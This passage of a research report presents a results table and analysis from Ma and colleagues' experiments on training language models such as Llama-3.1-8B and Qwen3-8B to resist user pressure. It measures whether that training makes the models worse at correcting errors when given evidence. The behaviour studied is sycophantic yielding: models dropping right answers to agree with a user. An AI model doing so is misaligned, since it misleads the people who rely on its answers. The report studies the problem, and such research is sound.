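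| Test | Resistance training: right answers lost | Errors corrected by the note | Joint training: right answers lost | Errors corrected by the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (true or false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

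The drop was largest on EX-FEVER, where Llama-3.1-8B had corrected about 80% of its errors when given evidence. A fall of 53.7 points would leave it correcting only about a quarter. On PopQA, however, the same kind of training made it both more resistant to pressure and more responsive to evidence.

Across the four models and four tests, resistance training reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of 16 cases. In 9 of those 12, at least one of the two measures of updating got worse. A measure fell by more than 10 points in five of the nine cases, but the largest fall in the other four was 5.2 points. On TruthfulQA, which had only about 120 test questions, Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point decline on the user-opinion measure amounts to about two answers. The large declines are still good evidence that resistance training can seriously impair updating.

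Joint training reduced the problem but did not remove it. It lowered yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in 10 of 16 cases, but 7 of the 16 still showed some trade-off. Qwen3-8B, which had initially yielded least, did worst. Resistance training made it yield more on all four tests.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because yielding and updating use many of the same parts of the network. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for one behaviour were also among the 50 most important for the other. But they identified both sets by comparing conversations with and without a second message. Some of the shared neurons may therefore respond to any follow-up message, and a comparison with a neutral message would separate out this effect. Activation steering designed to keep the two behaviours apart gave only modest gains, some as small as a single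 question.

Ma and colleagues' reference notes always supported the right answer. In ordinary use, notes may be irrelevant or wrong, and irrelevant sentences led Tran's models to abandon many right answers. A model trained to update more readily could therefore abandon right answers when the evidence is bad, as well as fix errors when it is good. Ma and colleagues did not record confidence, so their experiments do not show whether resistance training entrenches errors more when the model is confident in them.
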